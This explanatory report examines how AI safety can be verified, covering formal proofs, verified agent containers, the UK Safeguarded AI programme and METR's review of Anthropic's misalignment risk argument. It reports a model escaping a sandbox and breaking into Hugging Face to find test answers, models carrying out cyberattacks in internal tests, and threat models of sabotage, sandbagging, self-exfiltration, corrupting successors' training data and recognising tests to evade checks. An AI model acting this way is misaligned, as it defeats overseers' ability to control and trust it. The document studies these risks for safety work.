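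Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to objections of this kind. They argue that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a real advantage, because an inspector can measure the robot's brakes on a wet floor without knowing anything about the proof. If the proof was sound and the robot still goes too fast near a person, she knows that one of a short list of premises was false. A developer who had relied only on tests could not give her such a list.

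An inspector can't examine an assumption that no one wrote down. Assumptions that pass separate checks may also fail together, as when brakes can handle a heavy load or a wet floor but not both at once. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want systems to monitor for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a safe backup. Krentsel and colleagues similarly want developers to release software gradually and revise their assumptions when something unexpected happens.

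Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become capable enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a plan needs a model that is accurate about its own steps, whereas a guarantee needs one that covers everything that could go wrong. An AI system's knowledge of the world might also be in a form that no one can read or use in a proof.

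### Proving the container safe instead of the AI

A safety proof can rely on fewer assumptions if it covers only the software around an AI model and not the model itself. An AI agent usually acts through a framework, which is ordinary software that carries out the model's requests to read files or use tools. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) assume the model could make any request, and prove that the framework will never carry out a forbidden one.

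They applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework. Their policy allows it to read files only inside a chosen folder, use only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. If the model requests a file outside the folder, the framework rejects the request. The proof covers every sequence of requests that the framework can receive, so it holds however capable or hostile the model is.

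The guarantee has limits, which Moon and Varshney set out clearly:

- Every effect the agent can have must pass through the framework. The proof doesn't cover flaws in the operating system or other routes to the network.
- The theorem is about a mathematical model of the framework and not the running Python program. The model leaves out timing, hardware faults and what happens when several processes run at once.
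- The policy restricts actions and not the meaning of what the AI writes, so it can't prevent lies or manipulation.
- The guarantee is only as strong as the list of actions is narrow. If one permitted action is "run any command", the proof achieves very little.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the first limit. According to Krentsel and colleagues, an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly isolated environment. It exploited an unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with code packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. No one had formally verified that environment, but a proof about an agent's framework would not have covered this kind of flaw in software outside the framework.

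Moon and Varshney write that a verified container is "not a complete safety solution" and recommend combining it with other methods. They do not claim that developers can ignore what the AI is trying to do, though the paper's subtitle could suggest this by describing the guarantees as "independent of alignment".

### Is certification impossible?

Ayushi Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no one could have a fully general method for certifying that AI systems are aligned, meaning that they behave as they should on every possible input. Such a method would need to be

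- sound, so that it never certifies a misaligned system,
- complete, so that it certifies every aligned system, and
- tractable, so that it runs in polynomial time.

Agarwal argues that a method can have any two of these properties but never all three, and gives two reasons.

Established results in computer science limit what formal verification can do. Checking whether a common type of neural network has a given property on all inputs is NP-complete, so no method can do it quickly for every network unless P equals NP, which few experts believe. For systems that can perform any computation given unlimited memory, no program can always determine whether such a property holds, however long it runs. Agarwal acknowledges that this second result does not apply to deployed language models, because their memory is limited.

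These results rule out a method that works for every system, but a developer needs to certify only one system. For example, no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop, but it is easy to prove that a program that only prints one word will stop. A developer can also choose a design that makes the proof easier. Dalrymple and colleagues don't ask for completeness, so a verifier could meet their requirements even if it rejected many safe systems. Agarwal accepts that sound and tractable methods exist for limited ranges of inputs.

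Agarwal's other reason is that a fast method can test only a finite number of inputs. Suppose a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold. We count the system as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two values. A verifier that tests no input in that interval must either certify both systems, which is unsound, or reject both, which is incomplete.

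This argument works only if the verifier has to judge a system by its outputs. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole system, so it could read the threshold and compare it with 0.05. That method is sound, complete and fast for these systems. Finite proofs also commonly cover infinitely many cases. For example, the inductive proof about the sum of the first n numbers covers every n. In an experiment Agarwal reports, a method that uses a network's weights certified 49% of a region of possible inputs, which includes infinitely many points.

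The conclusion that no method can have all three properties still holds, because the NP-completeness results are enough to support it. The argument about finite inputs is a good reason not to accept tests alone as a certificate, just as the lender's records could not reveal the flaw in the loan explanation, but it doesn't show that proofs are impossible. Agarwal also assumes that someone has already defined alignment mathematically, so the argument doesn't address the harder question of whether the definition is right.

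### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and transport. This was meant to build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

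ARIA has since changed the programme considerably. It first dropped a strand on training specialised AI systems to write models and proofs. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI systems were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA put the strand's £18 million towards software tools for writing and checking formal models instead.

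ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight projects that share £22 million, on subjects ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on Android devices. Existing projects on physical systems, such as one on medicine supply chains, will run to their planned end. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

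ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for better cybersecurity, not to any difficulty in modelling the physical world. Still, the new focus makes the guarantees easier to connect to reality, because a programming language has rules that define what a program should do, and there are no such rules for how people behave in a warehouse. The programme also invited teams to ARIA's separate funding track for adversarial evaluation, in which specialists attack systems to find weaknesses.

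### Who has to understand the specification

AI systems can now write long formal proofs, and Dalrymple and colleagues don't think people need to understand them. A simple checker, which might be a few hundred lines of code written by a person, can verify the proofs. People can rely on the checker if they understand the statement being proved, as with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

For a safety guarantee, however, that statement includes the specification and the world model, which AI systems may also write. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will need to understand and audit carefully.

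Moon and Varshney ran into this problem when they used Claude models to write both the specifications and the proofs. In one comparison, the AI had access to the program's code while it wrote the safety property. The required template had no field for the type of action the program took, so the AI left the closest field empty. The condition on everything in that field was then true because the field was empty, just as "every person the scanner detects is safe" is true if the scanner never detects anyone. The specification passed all three of the researchers' quality checks, and the verifier accepted the proof, but part of the program's behaviour was unmonitored.

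A safety engineer who understood that specification could have noticed that it ruled nothing out. Someone could test whether she understands a specification by asking her what it allows. For the warehouse, they could ask whether the robot may travel at full speed towards a person 3 metres away, and whether the arm may swing quickly at someone standing beside it. The specification allows both, although the controller does not allow the first. If either answer surprises her, she has found a difference between what she wants and what the proof guarantees.

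More ambitious systems would be harder to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest guarantees for an AI that gives medical advice, based on a model of the human body, and for one that proposes ways to stabilise the climate. No single person could check such a world model, so specialists would have to examine different parts and rely on one another's testimony about the rest. Experts also cannot settle the specification alone. An engineer can measure how hard the robot brakes, but the warehouse workers have a stake in how fast it may move beside them. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the public to have a say in which risks are acceptable.

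AI systems could help audit specifications, for example by finding situations in which two proposed specifications give different results. But an AI that both writes a specification and chooses the examples used to check it could, accidentally or deliberately, leave out the ones that reveal the specification's flaws. At least some of the examples should therefore come from people, or from an AI system that did not help write the specification.

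## An outside review of a developer's safety argument

Developers can't yet prove that the most capable language models are safe, so they make the case in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. METR, the non-profit that tested models with planted clues, then reviewed its section on misalignment, which means a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend.

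### Anthropic's argument

That section is about the risk that models with wide access inside an organisation tamper with its systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might hold back effort on safety research, corrupt the data used to train its successors or copy itself to outside computers. The report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, including one it had not released.

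Anthropic concludes that the risk is low. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company rated it "very low" in February but raised the rating because of security incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

Anthropic gives different reasons for different kinds of misalignment:

| Misalignment | Why Anthropic expects little harm |
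|---|---|
| Already known | The expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably limit it. |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | It very probably doesn't exist. If it did, safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm. |
| Unknown, severe and confined to certain contexts | The expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably limit it. |

Much of this depends on a further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get round the checks Anthropic relies on. If models can't hide misalignment, then finding none is good evidence that there is none. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a model is severely misaligned at 10%, and that the checks never flag a well-behaved model. Finding nothing then lowers that chance to about 0.6% if the checks would catch a misaligned model 95% of the time, but only to about 8% if they would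 catch it 20% of the time. Anthropic lists as limitations of its argument that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and might recognise tests more often.

### METR's verdict

The best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. The reviewers thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that a higher risk would have been detected.

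Jurkovic and colleagues therefore accepted the conclusion but not Anthropic's explanation for it. Their reasoning overlaps with Anthropic's, since the claim about covert capabilities is also a claim about what the models can't do. But Anthropic's case also depends on the training having worked and the safeguards holding, and the reviewers did not base their agreement on either.

Both explanations imply that the risk from the models of July 2026 is low, just as the loan officer's rule and the lender's model agreed on every tested record. They differ about more capable models. If good training and strong safeguards kept the risk low, it could stay low in the next model, but if the models simply weren't capable enough to do much damage, the risk will rise as they improve. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have no reason to expect the risk to rise.

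METR had criticized Anthropic's reasoning before, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued in its February report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The argument therefore failed the standard of verifying, though its conclusion could still be true.

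### Who relied on whose word

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could check whether the reasons supported the conclusion, but they could not repeat the tests. They would have had little chance of noticing if Anthropic had misreported or omitted a result.

| Reader | Could check | Had to accept on someone's word |
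|---|---|---|
| METR | Whether the argument holds up, including the unpublished parts | That Anthropic described its tests and incidents accurately |
| The public | Whether the published argument holds up | The same, and METR's account of the unpublished parts |

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Members of the public can't judge whether the examples justify that view, or whether another evaluator would have considered them unimportant.

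Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, which gave METR a reason to be polite. METR still published an unwelcome finding, which makes its word more credible. It also reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of METR's conclusions changed before publication, though readers have to take its word for that too.

Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Any criticism Claude makes could be useful because people can follow it up, but its reassurance would be worth very little, since a misaligned model that was good at hiding this would presumably offer the same reassurance.

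METR had much more access for its next reviews, published in November, which concern how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. Anthropic had said that its models had not reached this threshold, which SiliconANGLE describes as a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to help.

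METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from rival developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Greater access gave METR better grounds for its conclusions, but outsiders had to trust its interpretation of the redacted evidence, where its judgement mattered most.

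Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued against this kind of reliance about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she thinks the scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own views, partly so that they can tell good evaluators from lenient ones. She also doubts that "verifying" is the right word for what evaluators do now, because companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and no one has a settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control.

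Others doubt that METR is independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The blogger SE Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, was responding to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. This is a strong objection about enforcement. When it comes to METR's testimony, it gives readers a reason to discount the reassurances but little reason to discount the criticisms.

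### When it is reasonable to rely on others

A reader who believes METR's conclusions has little of the evidence for them and may not understand the rest. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such a belief can still be rational. If Ann has good reasons to think that Ben has good reasons for a belief, she has good reasons to share it, even if she doesn't know Ben's reasons and couldn't follow them. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or in such cases only the group knows. Anyone who refused to rely on others would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

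In a 1991 paper, Hardwig added that this reliance depends on the expert's character. The expert has to be honest, competent and careful, and recognise the limits of what she knows. Jurkovic and colleagues do well on the last of these, because they present their verdict as a best guess and say what they are unsure of. But a reader can't get more from testimony than the witness offers, so their review gives readers only a best guess that the risk is low, not an assurance.

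Time is another reason to rely on others. Reading the original 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at one line a second, without stopping to think, would take about 590 eight-hour days. ARC accepts that an explanation of a large network might be as big as the network. If even the shortest adequate explanation takes longer to convey than the listener has, she has to trust someone or something that has worked through it.

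However, people can easily give up too soon. Sernau and his colleagues cut the Riemann proof to about 76,000 lines within days, so its original length was no guide to how much there was to explain. The argument also doesn't apply to Anthropic's withheld examples, which METR could presumably describe in a few minutes. Confidentiality may be a good reason to withhold an explanation, but it is a different reason, and the people who choose secrecy benefit from it.

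Hardwig was writing about people. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the idea to machines in 2018, in a paper on computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. In their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She doesn't have to see how it reached them. They name four sources of evidence for reliability, which are much easier to find for a weather forecast than for a judgement about catastrophic risk:

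| Source of evidence | Weather forecast | Judgement that catastrophic risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Forecasters compare the results with the weather. | There has been no catastrophe to compare it with. |
| Robustness | Several separate models agree. | METR agrees, but it worked from Anthropic's own report. |
| Past successes and failures | There are many thousands of forecasts. | There are few reports, and the models keep changing. |
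| Expert knowledge | The physics is well established. | Cotra calls the science "nascent". |

Critics question whether the account works even in easier cases. One objection, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against reliabilism in general in 1998, is that the process behind any result can be classified in many ways. The process behind METR's verdict can be classified as a METR review, a review based only on a company's document, or a prediction about systems no one has seen before. Each of these types could have a different success rate, and reliabilism has no rule for deciding which one counts.

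In 2022, Eamon Duede, who with De Toffoli criticised the Riemann proof, argued that the grounds for relying on scientific instruments and experts do not carry over to deep learning. People usually know why a thermometer works, and they can question an expert and hold her to the standards of her profession. A neural network fits neither description well. Duede did not deny that scientists could be justified in relying on one, but he thought philosophers still had to explain how.

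### Explanations and felt trust

Many developers and regulators hope that explanations will make people trust AI systems more. Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis tested this assumption in a 2025 meta-analysis that pooled the results of 90 studies. They found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much its users trusted it. They concluded that explanations contribute to trust but are not the main influence on it.

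This is a finding about felt trust. Trust is warranted if it would change with the system's reliability, and a correlation between explanations and trust can't show that. Suppose a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its users accept 70% of each. If explanations raise both figures to 85%, users will report more trust on a questionnaire. They now accept 68 right answers instead of 56, but also 17 wrong answers instead of 14, and are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The law students in the bail study trusted a biased model more when the explanation concealed its bias, and a result like theirs would strengthen the correlation.

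To measure warranted trust, researchers would have to vary both the explanation and the quality of the system. A good explanation should make people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, so it should lower overall trust in a poor system.

### What should license deployment

If neither a feeling of trust nor an explanation is enough, regulators need some other basis for deciding whether people may use a system. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that "verifiers, not interpretability alone" should license deployment. By verification they mean much more than checking the steps of an argument. They would require that

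- the permission covers a specific use,
- outsiders can check the evidence,
- someone monitors the system after release,
- a named party is responsible for it,
- people it affects can appeal, and
- there is a procedure for withdrawing permission.

A system that lacks any one of these should not get permission, however well it does on the others. In this report's terms, they are conditions for warranted trust.

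Konrad and colleagues compare AI systems to surgeons. A hospital lets a surgeon operate on the strength of her training, exams and results, without a theory of how her brain works, and it can stop her if things go wrong. They add that seeing inside a system doesn't necessarily improve what it does. One clinical study they cite found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal activity and how well the model's output reflected it. Their proposal is far from standard practice, though. In a review they cite of American regulatory documents for AI medical devices, only 9% contained a forward-looking study of how the device would perform after release.

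In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that understanding AI matters. He expected AI systems to become so powerful and autonomous that he found it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". The best argument for the stronger view that inner understanding is indispensable is that a system might behave well only while people are testing it. In relevant evidence from Konrad and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling records of tests from records of real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was not far below the human score of 0.92.

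The comparison with surgeons works well for a lender's model. Its mistakes are limited and eventually show up in the records, and a refused applicant can appeal. A regulator can withdraw permission after the first few hundred bad decisions without anyone needing to understand the weights. The comparison works less well for the risks METR reviewed, because withdrawing permission is little use if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. METR's main reason for reassurance was that the models were not capable enough, and outside tests could support this as long as the models were not deliberately underperforming. That reason will not last as models improve, and tests will be less able to replace it if models also get better at recognising when they are being tested.

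At that point, evidence from inside the system would be very valuable, but current interpretability methods can't reliably tell a true account of a network from a false one. Insisting on inner understanding would therefore mean keeping such systems out of use until the methods improve, which some people would accept. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued more modestly in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably detect deception by itself but is worth having as one defence among several. Konrad and colleagues could agree, since they accept that internal evidence can reveal things about a system's objectives that other evidence misses. None of their six conditions requires such evidence, though, and a seventh condition requiring it would be reasonable for a system capable of deceiving its testers.
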